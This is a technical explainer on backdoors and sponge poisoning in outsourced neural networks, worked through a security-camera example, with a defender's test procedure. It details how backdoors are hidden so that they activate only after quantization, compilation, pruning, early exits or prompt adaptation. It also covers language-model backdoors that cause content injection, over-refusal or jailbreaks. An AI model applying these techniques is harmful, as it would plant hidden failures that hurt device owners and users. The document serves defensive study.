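| The correct answers are close to | Inputs must be | What the owner needs | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function | Uniform over a convex region | Some queries to the model, whose number doesn't grow with $n$; no labelled data | Allowable error grows by a factor of $20n$ |
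| A polynomial of degree $d$ | Uniform over a convex region | Queries in proportion to $d$; no labelled data | Grows by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$ |
| Certain yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees | Uniformly random bits | Queries and labelled data, to build a whole clean model | Stays of the same order |

If the noise in the correct labels is harmless, an improved method for linear functions reduces the growth to about $n^{9/10}$, but it needs some labelled data. The attacker then can't shift the average answer for any chosen input but can still make the answers more variable.

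These results apply better to simple sensors than to cameras. A device that estimates temperature from eight voltages might follow a nearly linear rule, but its maker could probably fit that rule without outsourcing the training. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their work as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day protect real models.

### Which theorems apply to the camera

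The camera's classifier is a compact convolutional network whose last layer produces ten class scores. Training starts from random weights and adjusts every layer.

| Result | Does it apply to this network? |
|---|---|
| Signature backdoor, 2022 | Yes, for a tester who can only query the model. An owner with the weights may notice the added part. |
| Random-features backdoors, 2022 | No. Training changes the first layer, and the network has several layers. |
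| Planted blind spot, July 2026 | No. The first layer isn't a fixed random matrix, and the ten-class output breaks the condition on distances. |
| Limit on poisoning, October 2026 | Yes, if the attacker works only through labels and the owner has enough examples of the trigger. It doesn't limit a dishonest trainer. |
| Removal without detection, 2024 | No. Photographs aren't uniformly distributed, and their classes don't follow a nearly linear or low-degree rule. |

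Even if the linear method applied, the allowable error would grow by a factor of about three million for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values.

The signature backdoor would also be hard to trigger through a camera, because the attacker needs exact control over many input values, and light, distance and sensor noise change them. It would be easier to use if the attacker could feed image files directly to the classifier. The 2022 paper suggests that error-correcting codes could make the trigger tolerate some disturbance, but it doesn't test this on photographs.

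These theorems leave open whether the camera's network can hide a backdoor from every efficient white-box test. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two papers from May 2026 that come closer to ordinary image classifiers. One, by Eggen and colleagues, hides a backdoor in a network's internal representations and reports that it withstood several defences in experiments. The other, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, claims computational undetectability for pretrained classifiers. Its claim, like that of the 2022 ReLU construction, relies on the difficulty of finding a planted sparse pattern. This attack changes the weights directly, so replaying the end of the training run could expose it even if no scanner can, provided the change exceeds the replay's tolerance.

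## Testing again after the model is compressed, converted or adapted

The scans described so far examine the full-precision file, but the camera runs a version whose weights have been rounded to 8 bits and compiled for the chip. The maker may later adapt the network for another product. A trainer who expects one of these steps can prepare a backdoor that becomes active only when the model's owner performs that step.

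### How rounding can carry a backdoor

Suppose a layer has a quantization step of 0.1. Weights of 0.149 and 0.151 differ by 0.002, which hardly affects the full-precision model's answers. Rounding turns them into 0.1 and 0.2, so the difference becomes 50 times as large.

Rounding can also erase differences between weights. If every weight between 0.05 and 0.15 is rounded to 0.1, an attacker can move a weight anywhere in that interval and change the file that the owner tests without changing the file that ships. In the earlier camera layer example, the step is 0.005, so each weight can be up to 0.0025 above or below its rounded value. That is a very small change for one weight, but the attacker can change millions at once and choose the direction for each.

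*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves that two full-precision models can behave differently even though they round to the same quantized model. Testing the full-precision model therefore can't guarantee how the quantized one behaves.

A quantization-conditioned backdoor exploits this gap. Write $W$ for the full-precision weights, $Q(W)$ for the quantized ones, $x$ for an ordinary picture with correct label $y$, $x_t$ for the same picture with the trigger, and $y_t$ for the attacker's chosen answer. The attacker wants four conditions to hold:

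$$f_W(x) = y, \quad f_W(x_t) = y, \quad f_{Q(W)}(x) = y, \quad f_{Q(W)}(x_t) = y_t.$$

For the camera, they look like this:

| Picture | Answer of the full-precision model | Answer of the 8-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Person without the sticker | Person | Person |
| Person with the sticker | Person | Empty scene |

Only the bottom right cell is wrong, so even trying the correct trigger on the full-precision model reveals nothing.

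### The attack on TensorFlow Lite

Ma and colleagues attacked TensorFlow Lite, Google's standard tool for converting models to run on phones and other small devices. Their attacker trains the model in two stages.

In the first stage, the attacker plants an ordinary backdoor by poisoning 1% of the training pictures. The backdoor works both at full precision and in the 8-bit version. In the second stage, he retrains the full-precision model on triggered pictures with their correct labels, so that it stops responding to the trigger. As he does this, he keeps every weight inside its rounding interval and holds each layer's scale fixed, so the finished model still rounds to the backdoored 8-bit model from the first stage.

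Ma and colleagues first tried to train for all four conditions at once, but the aims conflicted and the results varied widely from epoch to epoch. They report that an earlier attack by Tian and colleagues, which trained this way, succeeded 88.4% of the time on average against PyTorch's mobile tool, with a standard deviation of 27.8 points between runs. Training in two stages removed most of that variation.

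They tested three networks on three datasets. Three of the nine combinations are shown here:

| Data and network | Clean accuracy, full precision | Clean accuracy, 8 bits | Attack success, full precision | Attack success, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, VGG16 | 99.27% | 99.55% | 1.04% | 99.26% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.93% | 93.47% | 0.63% | 99.71% |
| German traffic signs, ResNet-50 | 98.65% | 99.11% | 0.27% | 99.52% |

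In all nine cases, the trigger worked at most 1.04% of the time at full precision and at least 98.79% of the time at 8 bits. The few successes at full precision are ordinary errors in which the model happens to predict the attacker's class. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor either. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored ResNet-18 scored slightly higher than one trained without a backdoor at both precisions.

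Small changes to the conversion don't remove the backdoor. The attack still succeeded at least 99.7% of the time when the sample photographs for the conversion came from another dataset, because those photographs set the scales of the activations and the backdoor depends on the weights. It also worked in two other TensorFlow Lite modes, which round the weights the same way. A version of the attack for PyTorch's mobile tool succeeded 99.5% of the time.

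When Ma and colleagues reported the attack to Google, the TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that tuning the tool couldn't prevent it, because it arises from post-training quantization in general. An attacker can exploit the rounding intervals of any tool that rounds weights predictably.

### Attacks that need no trigger

In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) trained models in a single stage to behave normally in floating point and maliciously after quantization. On CIFAR-10, their backdoor succeeded 9% to 29% of the time in floating point and 96% to 100% at 4 bits. Floating-point rates near 9% may not indicate a backdoor. They define success as the share of triggered test pictures that the model puts in the target class, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 pictures belong to that class, so a model without a backdoor would score about 10%.

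They also built models that stop working when quantized. One ResNet-18 scored 93.2% in floating point and 10.0% at 8 bits, no better than guessing. In another model, accuracy on a single class fell from 98.9% to zero at 8 bits, while overall accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.2%. The camera maker would notice both failures by repeating the accuracy test on the 8-bit file and checking each class separately. He probably wouldn't notice a third variant, in which quantization makes the model misclassify one particular picture.

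In language models, attackers often use quantization as the trigger, so the malicious behaviour affects everyone who uses the compressed model. Dardini and colleagues attacked two translation models, with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, by training them to confuse friendly and hostile forces when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. At 16-bit precision, the models made no such errors in testing. After quantization, they reversed up to 85.02% of the friend-or-foe identifications. The researchers generated the training and test messages with the same software, so the models may have learned the swap more easily than they would from real radio traffic.

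Switching to another quantizer doesn't reliably remove this kind of backdoor. Dardini and colleagues found that whether the backdoor survives depends on the model and on how the quantizer divides the range of weights, not just on the number of bits. For example, the 4-bit format NF4 has narrow rounding intervals near zero and wide ones for large weights, while ordinary 8-bit rounding spaces its values evenly. In one of the translation models, the backdoor survived more changes of quantizer when the attacker left the word embeddings and output layer unchanged during the repair stage, and translation quality stayed the same.

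An outsider has to guess which quantizer people will use, while an insider knows. Whoever trains the camera maker's model is an insider, because the order specifies the chip.

### Scanning the compressed model

A dormant backdoor has no effect in the full-precision model, so the owner also has to scan the quantized version. Scanners built for full-precision models often perform poorly on quantized ones.

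The small study by Pandey and Ye described earlier tested five defences against an ordinary backdoor on two datasets. The defences detected the backdoor in two of the ten tests at full precision and in none at 8 bits, although the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. At 4 bits, Neural Cleanse caught the backdoor in the traffic-sign model but missed it in the CIFAR-10 model. The 8-bit test used a mode that recalculates the range of activations for each input, whereas a chip like the camera's uses fixed ranges. These results are a good reason to distrust a scan that finds no backdoor in an 8-bit model, but they don't show that such scans can never find one.

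Ma and colleagues had more success with Neural Cleanse, which flagged four of their nine 8-bit models and, for those four, reconstructed a trigger that looked like the real one. ABS and MNTD missed the 8-bit backdoor. Neural Cleanse also missed a backdoor that works only on pictures from certain classes.

The shipped model is hard to scan partly because Neural Cleanse needs gradients, which a TensorFlow Lite file doesn't provide. The owner can multiply each integer weight by its layer's scale and load the results into a floating-point copy of the network. This copy has the rounded weights of the shipped file, including any backdoor they contain, and a scanner can calculate gradients through it. Ma and colleagues built a similar emulator for their attack because running the real 8-bit model on a laptop took about six seconds per picture.

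Someone has to write and check that emulator, and an owner who ships in several formats needs one for each. Ma and colleagues expect most owners to avoid this work and scan only the full-precision file, as the attacker hopes.

### Rounding some weights the other way

If the backdoor depends on every weight rounding as the attacker planned, the owner can disrupt it by rounding some weights differently. This adds the least error for weights nearly midway between two permitted values. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, rounding 0.149 up to 0.2 instead of down to 0.1 increases the error only from 0.049 to 0.051, whereas rounding 0.101 up to 0.2 would increase it from 0.001 to 0.099.

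EFRAP, a defence for image classifiers that Li and colleagues published in 2024, uses this idea. According to *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026), EFRAP chooses the rounding direction based on both the rounding errors and the activations. Using the activations keeps the layers' outputs on clean images close to those of the original model, so that the changed weights don't ruin its accuracy.

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, propose a simpler correction called QVec. The owner quantizes the model once and calculates how far each weight moved:

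$$\delta = Q(W) - W.$$

He then shifts the full-precision weights slightly in the opposite direction and quantizes again:

$$W' = W - \alpha\delta.$$

Yang, Tsai and Yu regard $\delta$ as the direction that leads from the harmless model to the malicious one, so subtracting some of it should lead away from the backdoor. What the shipped file contains, though, is $Q(W')$, and many weights round to the same value as before. For a fixed step $s$, it's easy to work out which ones change. The distance from the shifted weight to the old rounded value is

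$$|Q(W) - W'| = |Q(W) - W + \alpha\delta| = (1+\alpha)|\delta|.$$

The weight moves to a different value only if this distance exceeds half a step:

$$(1+\alpha)|\delta| > \frac{s}{2}.$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight 0.149 has $\delta = -0.049$, so the correction moves it to 0.1539, which rounds to 0.2. The weight 0.12 has $\delta = -0.02$ and moves to 0.122, which still rounds to 0.1. QVec therefore does much the same as EFRAP, except that it doesn't check the activations.

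The next table gives the smallest rounding error that leads to a change, and the share of weights that change if the errors are spread evenly between zero and half a step. That share is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

| $\alpha$ | Rounding error must exceed | Share of weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% of a step | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% of a step | 33% |
| 1 | 25% of a step | 50% |

The errors in an attacked model probably aren't spread evenly. The attacker's second stage pushes weights away from their backdoored values until they reach the edge of their rounding intervals, where even a small $\alpha$ changes them. This may explain why QVec can disable a backdoor without much loss of accuracy. An attacker who expects QVec could counter it by keeping the weights nearer the centre of their intervals, although this would leave less room to hide the backdoor.

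The step stays fixed in the camera's layers as long as $\alpha$ is at most 1. The largest weight in each layer sets the scale and has no rounding error, so the correction doesn't change it, and no other weight can become larger than it.

In tests by Yang, Tsai and Yu on ResNet-18, VGG13 and MobileNetV2, QVec reduced attack success to nearly zero at 8 and 4 bits while keeping clean accuracy high. They claim this only for quantization-conditioned backdoors and predictable rounding. QVec offers no protection if the backdoor already works at full precision.

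### Choosing the correction without attack samples

To choose $\alpha$, Yang, Tsai and Yu try several values and discard those that reduce clean accuracy too much, before or after quantization. From the rest, they pick the value with the lowest attack success rate, "if attack samples are available". An owner who had attack samples would already know the trigger and could reject the model. Seo and colleagues therefore list QVec among the defences that need feedback from the attack.

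Without samples, the owner can use the accuracy limit only to set an upper bound on $\alpha$. He could choose the largest value within that limit. For instance, if he accepts a 1% relative loss from an accuracy of 95%, the corrected model must score at least 94.05%. The largest $\alpha$ flips as many roundings as the limit allows, but he can't measure whether it flipped the right ones.

Random noise has the same problem. Ma and colleagues added a little noise to the full-precision weights before conversion, which shifted many of the integers by one and disabled the backdoor. With somewhat more noise, the attack success rate rose again, because the noise undid the second stage of the attack. The backdoor returned in the full-precision model and carried over to the 8-bit version. Even more noise destroyed both the backdoor and the model's accuracy. An owner who assumes that a stronger correction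 is always safer could therefore end up with a working backdoor.

He has two better ways to choose $\alpha$. He can scan the quantized model for a suspected trigger and, if he finds one, choose the $\alpha$ at which it stops working. Or he can set $\alpha$ in advance by attacking a few models of the same architecture himself, but this takes time and skill and covers only the attacks he tried.

Fine-tuning the whole full-precision model before conversion doesn't require choosing $\alpha$. It also works better against this attack than against ordinary backdoors, because the attack depends on millions of weights staying inside narrow intervals, and further training moves them out. In the *Qu-ANTI-zation* experiments, only retraining consistently removed the attack's effects, but retraining just the last layer for a new task left them in place.

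### Repairing the layers of a language model

Seo and colleagues designed ReQOR for language models, and it needs no attack samples. It compares each layer before and after quantization and restores the largest differences:

1. The owner runs harmless prompts through the quantized model and records what enters each layer.
2. He feeds each recorded input to both the full-precision and the quantized version of that layer and subtracts the outputs. Since both versions get the same input, errors from earlier layers don't affect the comparison.
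3. He works out the main directions in which the outputs differ.
4. He adds a small correction to the quantized layer that restores its full-precision output along those directions. With $f_F$ for the original layer, $f_Q$ for the quantized one and $P$ for the projection onto the chosen directions, the repaired layer computes $f_Q(z) + (f_F(z) - f_Q(z))P$.

The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, after an attack called ACL. In content injection, the model inserts the attacker's words. In over-refusal, it rejects harmless requests, and in jailbreak, it fulfils harmful ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

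| Model | Content injection | Over-refusal | Jailbreak | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized, no defence | 76.44% | 33.56% | 88.22% | 0 |
| Weaker noise | 0.00% | 8.00% | 33.11% | +1.09 points |
| Stronger noise | 0.00% | 3.11% | 0.22% | −0.51 points |
| QVec | 0.00% | 3.78% | 0.00% | −5.55 points |
| ReQOR, all directions | 0.00% | 1.11% | 0.00% | +2.97 points |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 0.00% | 5.56% | 2.44% | +1.74 points |

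QVec stopped the attack here, but it lowered the MMLU score by about 5 to 11 points across four language models. Yang, Tsai and Yu report that it preserved such scores in their tests. Each team tested its own method against its rivals', so owners should measure the loss on their own models.

Unlike most of the other defences, ReQOR also worked against an attack that doesn't rely on rounding intervals. In that attack, the trainer adds a few extremely large weights. Because the largest weight sets the step, they make the step so coarse that small weights round to zero. If the trainer added a weight of 6.35 to the camera's layer, where the largest is 0.635, the step would grow from 0.005 to 0.05, and every weight smaller than 0.025 in magnitude would round to zero. The camera maker can look for this attack by comparing each layer's scale with that of a clean model of the same design.

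The version with 32 directions needs about 3.2% more memory. But the camera maker can't simply adopt it, because Seo and colleagues tested only language models, and a chip that runs only compiled 8-bit operations may not be able to run the correction. ReQOR also uses the full-precision model as the standard of good behaviour, so it would restore a backdoor that was already active in that model.

### Tampered quantization tools

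An attacker who changes the software that does the rounding can put a backdoor in the shipped model even if the trainer is honest and the full-precision file is clean. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, called QURA.

A quantizer rounds each weight up or down. The malicious code adds a trigger to copies of the owner's sample photographs and works out which rounding choices would strengthen the model's response to that trigger. It locks in the choices that do so with little harm to ordinary answers, then rounds the remaining weights to preserve accuracy. The attacker never sees the training data or the photographs, since the code runs on the owner's machine or at a conversion service. On VGG-16, the attack succeeded 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by 0.8%. In a preliminary experiment, manipulated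 rounding had a much weaker effect at 8 bits than at 4, because finer steps limit how much the attacker can change each weight.

QVec's threat model excludes quantization tools supplied by the attacker, and a malicious tool could corrupt the corrected weights just as easily.

The owner can catch manipulated rounding with arithmetic if he chose plain rounding to the nearest value. Every shipped weight must then lie within half a step of the original:

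$$|Q(W) - W| \leq \frac{s}{2}.$$

In the camera's layer, the weight 0.1234 must become the integer 25. If the file contains 24, the tool rounded the wrong way, giving an error of 0.0034 when the limit is 0.0025. A short independent program can check all the weights in seconds, but it must first repeat any legitimate changes the converter makes before rounding, such as merging normalisation layers into their neighbours. This form of the check doesn't work with quantizers that choose rounding directions to improve accuracy, which is a good reason to avoid them unless the camera needs the extra accuracy. The check also can't detect the attack on TensorFlow Lite, in which every weight rounds correctly.

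### Compilers

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes how an attacker can prepare a model so that compiling it introduces a backdoor, even without the malicious compiler mentioned in an earlier section.

Compiled code produces slightly different numbers from the original program. The attacker builds a model in which these differences determine whether the trigger works. In tests with six models, three compilers and two hardware configurations, the models behaved like clean ones before compilation. After compilation, the trigger worked 100% of the time, and the answers to ordinary inputs didn't change.

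The same study reconstructed natural triggers for 31 of 100 real models that nobody had prepared in this way. Compilation can evidently change a model's answers without an attacker. The camera maker compiles the 8-bit file once more before shipping it, so testing that file on a desktop computer is not enough.

### Pruning and early exits

An owner who prunes a model to save memory and computation usually deletes the small weights. An attacker can put the backdoor in weights that will survive pruning and use the small weights to cancel it. Suppose one large weight adds 0.50 to the score for "empty scene" when the sticker is present, and ten small weights each subtract 0.05. The effects cancel out until the owner prunes the ten small weights, which leaves the 0.50 in place.

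*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports attack success rates above 89% on CIFAR-10 and 92% on German traffic signs after pruning, when the attacker knew how much the owner would prune. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) extends the idea to language models. Its attacker estimates which weights a user is likely to remove, and the attack worked with three pruning methods.

Cleaning a model before compression can leave a dormant backdoor behind. Some chips run faster if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, and *Silent Until Sparse* (2025) describes a backdoor attack that exploits this pattern. In one test, the defender cleaned the model before any weights were set to zero, using CLP, a method that removes channels with unusually strong effects. The trigger didn't work on the cleaned model, but it worked again after the owner imposed the pattern of zeros.

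A battery-powered camera might also save energy by stopping the model's computation early. The owner attaches small classifiers, called early exits, to some of the inner layers. If an exit classifies the picture as an empty scene with high enough confidence, the camera skips the remaining layers.

*Mind Your Heart* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor attack that takes effect when the owner converts an ordinary network into one with early exits. The attacker first adds his own exits and trains the early layers to make pictures containing a trigger look like his chosen class. He then trains the later layers to undo this effect, removes his exits and delivers the network. At this stage the network classifies triggered pictures correctly because every picture passes through all the layers. Once the owner adds exits, triggered pictures leave the network before the later layers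 can correct the answer. Training the new exits on clean data doesn't prevent this, because they learn from layers the attacker has already corrupted. The attack worked on ResNet-56, VGG-16 and MobileNet and evaded several methods for finding or removing backdoors.

### Adapting the model later

A year after launch, the camera maker might want a version that recognises forklifts in a warehouse. Visual prompt learning lets him reuse the network without changing its weights. He trains only a pattern of pixels, often a border around each picture, that adapts the network to the new task. A fixed table maps the old classes to the new ones. The method suits a chip that can't retrain most of a compiled model.

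*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor for models that their owners later adapt by learning a prompt. The backdoor needs both a learned prompt and a trigger to activate. The attacker doesn't know which prompt the owner will learn, so he learns one on similar data, adjusts the network so that the trigger works with that prompt, and repeats both steps. He then delivers the network without the prompt. In a test on ResNet-50, the trigger succeeded 98.66% of the time with the prompt the owner had learned for CIFAR-10. The backdoor also worked with prompts of a different form from the attacker's.

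Before adaptation, the trigger does nothing. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that the attack succeeded 0.10% of the time in one test without a prompt, the same rate as for a clean model. Neural Cleanse and ABS failed to flag any of the six poisoned models. MNTD detected the larger ones but missed most of the ResNets. CLP suppressed the backdoor but left the models too damaged to use.

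The attack works only if the owner chooses prompt learning and uses the class table that the provider recommends. The attacker also needs a fairly good idea of the later task. In one test with unsuitable data, the adapted model was almost useless at its real job, which any owner would notice. A trainer who knows the camera maker's product plans could easily meet this requirement. Nobody has reported the attack outside a laboratory.

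### A test procedure for the file that ships

The camera maker starts with the full-precision model that passed the earlier scans and with the 5,000 photographs he set aside for the final test.

1. He makes every planned change first. If the product will use pruning, early exits or a learned prompt, he adds them now, so that the later steps test the finished network.
2. He converts the model himself on a clean machine, with a pinned version of the tool and plain rounding to the nearest value. If he doubts the trainer, he fine-tunes the whole network on other clean photographs before converting it. If the trainer delivered an 8-bit file, he asks for the full-precision weights too and does the conversion again.
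3. He checks the arithmetic. Every rounded weight must lie within half a step of its original, and every layer's scale should resemble that of an honest model with the same architecture.
4. He rebuilds a floating-point copy from the rounded weights and scans it for every class. He sets the alarm threshold with clean models that he has converted in the same way, because thresholds from full-precision models may not apply.
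5. He searches for a patch that makes the rounded copy give a chosen answer while the full-precision model still answers correctly. This follows directly from the four conditions, and it should ignore natural shortcuts such as the leash that means "dog", which fool both versions. It still needs testing in experiments, and it can't find a backdoor that works at both precisions.
6. He compiles the model, installs it on a real camera and runs all 5,000 photographs through it. At six seconds per picture, an 8-bit model on a laptop would take more than eight hours, but the camera's chip is built for this work. The same run can record energy use.
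7. He compares the camera's answers with the full-precision model's, picture by picture and class by class. Suppose 40 pictures change from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right. The net loss is 5 pictures, or 0.1 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{75}/5{,}000$, about 0.17 points.
8. He prints any suspicious patches from steps 4 and 5, along with a few random ones, and holds them in front of the camera at several distances. If a patch fools the camera but not the full-precision model on the same pictures, he rejects the file and keeps the evidence.
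9. He records the hash of the compiled file and signs exactly that file for release.

Testing with the ordinary photographs in steps 6 and 7 can show whether a model loses accuracy or fails on one class after conversion. Finding a hidden trigger requires the searches in steps 4 and 5.

A passing test result applies only to the combination of model, converter, compiler and chip that was tested. If the maker changes the compiler version, buys a different chip or adapts the network for the warehouse, he has a new file and must repeat the procedure from the first step the change affects.

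## Measuring energy use and speed on the target device

In sponge poisoning, a trainer makes a model use more energy or time on every input while keeping it accurate. The attack needs no trigger, so nobody has to approach the camera.

### How zeros save energy

Many networks use ReLU, which turns negative values into zeros. Multiplying a zero by a weight adds nothing to the next layer's sum, so a chip can skip the multiplication and its memory access. This is called zero-skipping. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that on average 44% of a network's operations involve a zero.

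*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), notes that ordinary GPU software generally doesn't skip zero activations. *The SkipSponge Attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2024) reports that the zero-skipping accelerators discussed in the earlier sponge papers have not been built as physical chips, and that their designers assessed them with simulators.

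Some phone chips skip calculations involving zeros. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) cites the Exynos 9820, which performs 3.6 trillion operations per second per watt on a network without zero weights and 11.5 trillion when 75% of the weights are zero. Sponge poisoning, however, removes zeros from the activations, not the weights.

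### Counting activations instead of enlarging them

Cinà and colleagues' attacker changes the training objective to

$$\min_w \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(x,y,w) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in P} E(x,w).$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss on the training set $D$, and $E$ estimates the energy the model uses to process a picture. The minus sign rewards high energy use, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. The attacker applies the second term only to a subset $P$ of the training pictures, because Cinà and colleagues also wanted to cover attackers who control only a few training updates.

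The energy term should count non-zero activations, but a plain count jumps from 0 to 1 and gives training no slope to follow. Cinà and colleagues therefore use a smooth version, which they add up over all layers. For a layer with activations $\phi_j$, it is

$$\hat\ell_0(\phi) = \sum_j \frac{\phi_j^2}{\phi_j^2 + \sigma}.$$

This example uses a layer with activations 0, 0, 0.1 and 2, and $\sigma = 0.0001$. The last column shows each activation squared for comparison.

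| Activation | Smooth count | Squared size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100/0.0101 ≈ 0.990 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4/4.0001 ≈ 1.000 | 4 |
| Total | 1.990 | 4.01 |

The smooth count is close to the true count of 2. If the attacker raises the last activation from 2 to 3, the smooth count hardly changes, while the total squared size jumps to 9.01. The chip does no extra work, because that activation was already non-zero. If the attacker instead changes the two zeros to 0.1, the smooth count rises to 3.970 and the chip has to process all four values, but the total squared size rises only to 4.03.

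An earlier attack on inputs maximised the size of the activations. When Cinà and colleagues tried this during training, it mostly made active neurons more active and left inactive ones at zero. Large activations also conflict with weight decay, a common training term that keeps weights small, while many small activations do not conflict with it. In the worst case, VGG16 trained on a set of celebrity faces (CelebA), the size-based attack cut accuracy from 77.1% to 18.9% and reduced energy use.

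A large $\sigma$ undercounts small activations. At $\sigma = 0.01$, an activation of 0.1 counts as only half. If $\sigma$ is extremely small, the smooth count becomes almost as abrupt as the plain count and training stalls. Values between 0.0001 and 0.000001 worked best in the experiments.

### Results in the simulator

Cinà and colleagues measured the attack with a simulator of a zero-skipping chip. They report the energy ratio, the energy used with zero-skipping divided by the energy used without it. A ratio of 1 means the chip skips nothing. The table gives their results for an attacker who controlled 5% of the training updates and used a large $\lambda$.

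| Data and network | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy, poisoned | Energy ratio, honest | Energy ratio, poisoned | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.923 | 0.906 | 0.749 | 0.915 | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.689 | 0.889 | 29% |
| German traffic signs, ResNet18 | 0.947 | 0.940 | 0.767 | 0.955 | 25% |
| German traffic signs, VGG16 | 0.933 | 0.909 | 0.708 | 0.948 | 34% |
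| CelebA, ResNet18 | 0.762 | 0.787 | 0.673 | 0.975 | 45% |
| CelebA, VGG16 | 0.771 | 0.796 | 0.627 | 0.978 | 56% |

On CelebA, the poisoned models are more accurate than the honest ones, so an owner who chose a model by accuracy would pick a poisoned one. Cinà and colleagues suspect that using more neurons lets the network use smaller weights, which makes its decisions smoother. Controlling 15% of the updates instead of 5% made little difference.

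The ratio can't exceed 1, so if an honest model has a ratio of $r$, the attack can multiply its energy use by at most $1/r$. This limit is 1.34 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and 1.59 for VGG16 on CelebA.

Te Lintelo and colleagues independently reran the attack and reproduced the energy figures more closely than the accuracy figures. Their poisoned ResNet-18 used 22.6% more energy on CIFAR-10 and lost one point of accuracy. VGG-16 lost 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on German traffic signs, where Cinà and colleagues had reported losses of 0.4 and 2.4 points. An accuracy test would catch a 14-point loss, but the two teams used different settings, and a trainer can try several before delivering a model.

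How much this matters to a customer depends on the classifier's share of the camera's energy use. Suppose the classifier uses 40% of the energy and the battery lasts 180 days. A classifier that needs 22% more energy raises total consumption by 8.8% and shortens battery life to about 165 days. If the classifier needs 56% more energy, the battery lasts about 147 days.

### Tests on real phones

Wang and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 on CIFAR-10 and ran them on phones with either Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 or the older Snapdragon 845. An app made 100 passes through the test images with each model. Before each run, the researchers charged the phone fully, switched it to flight mode, closed all other apps and dimmed the screen. They logged the first ten passes separately because the phone slowed down once it got hot.

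On the 8 Gen 1, the honest MobileNetV3 used 16% of the battery. Poisoned versions used 17%, 20% and 21% as $\lambda$ rose from 1 to 10 to 20, as one would expect if the effect were real. On the 845, the honest model also used 16%, and the same poisoned versions used 18%, 19% and 18%.

The app also recorded current and voltage, which Wang and colleagues used to calculate average power. Multiplying power by running time gives energy, and the energy figures are much less alarming. The last three columns cover only the 90 passes after the phone had warmed up, and the MobileNetV3 rows use the strongest attack.

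| Network and chip | Battery used, honest → poisoned | Change in power | Change in running time | Change in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, 8 Gen 1 | 16% → 21% | +12% | −9% | +2% |
| MobileNetV2, 8 Gen 1 | 16% → 20% | −1% | +0.4% | −1% |
| MobileNetV3, 845 | 16% → 18% | +1% | −2% | −0.4% |
| MobileNetV2, 845 | 14% → 16% | −3% | +4% | +1% |

For MobileNetV2 on the newer chip, the battery display shows a quarter more consumption, but the power readings show no increase. Even for MobileNetV3, the poisoned model used only slightly more energy, because it drew more power but finished sooner.

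The battery display may be less accurate than the current readings. For MobileNetV3 on the 8 Gen 1, the recorded currents and times over all 100 passes add up to about 1,043 milliampere-hours for the honest model and 1,081 for the poisoned one. That is 22.7% and 23.5% of the phone's 4,600 milliampere-hour battery, while the display showed 16% and 21%. But the current readings come from the phone's own software, so they could also be wrong. Wang and colleagues give a single figure for each setting and do not indicate how much it would vary between runs.

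They conclude that newer chips with better accelerators may be more vulnerable. Two phones are too few to show this, and te Lintelo and colleagues cite a separate test in which sponge poisoning drained the battery 15% faster on low-end phones. The simulator results are good evidence that a trainer can remove the zeros without ruining accuracy. The phone tests are weak evidence that this makes a real device use much more energy, so the camera maker has to measure it on his own chip.

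### Why an energy limit helps only partly

The owner could write a maximum energy use into the contract, but it is hard to choose the number before anyone has trained the model. In the simulator, the energy ratios of honestly trained models range from 0.627 to 0.767, depending on the network and the data.

If the owner sets the limit at 0.80 to leave room for an honest trainer, an attacker can still raise energy use above that of an honestly trained model by about 7% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and almost 28% for VGG16 on CelebA. Cinà and colleagues point out that an attacker can lower $\lambda$ until the model just meets the limit. Lowering $\lambda$ to 1, for example, reduced the poisoned ResNet18's ratio on CIFAR-10 from 0.915 to 0.847.

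A limit is still useful because it caps the damage and gives the owner a clear reason to refuse the model. The limit becomes much tighter if the contract defines it relative to an honestly trained model of the same design.

### Repairing a poisoned model

An owner can reverse the attack by changing the minus sign in front of $\lambda$ to a plus and training the model further. Training then penalises non-zero activations. Cinà and colleagues tried this on the models they had poisoned most heavily, with these results for three of them:

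| Data and network | Energy ratio, poisoned → repaired | Honest ratio | Accuracy, poisoned → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.922 → 0.770 | 0.749 | 0.909 → 0.904 |
| German traffic signs, VGG16 | 0.956 → 0.912 | 0.708 | 0.932 → 0.903 |
| CelebA, VGG16 | 0.984 → 0.555 | 0.627 | 0.797 → 0.787 |

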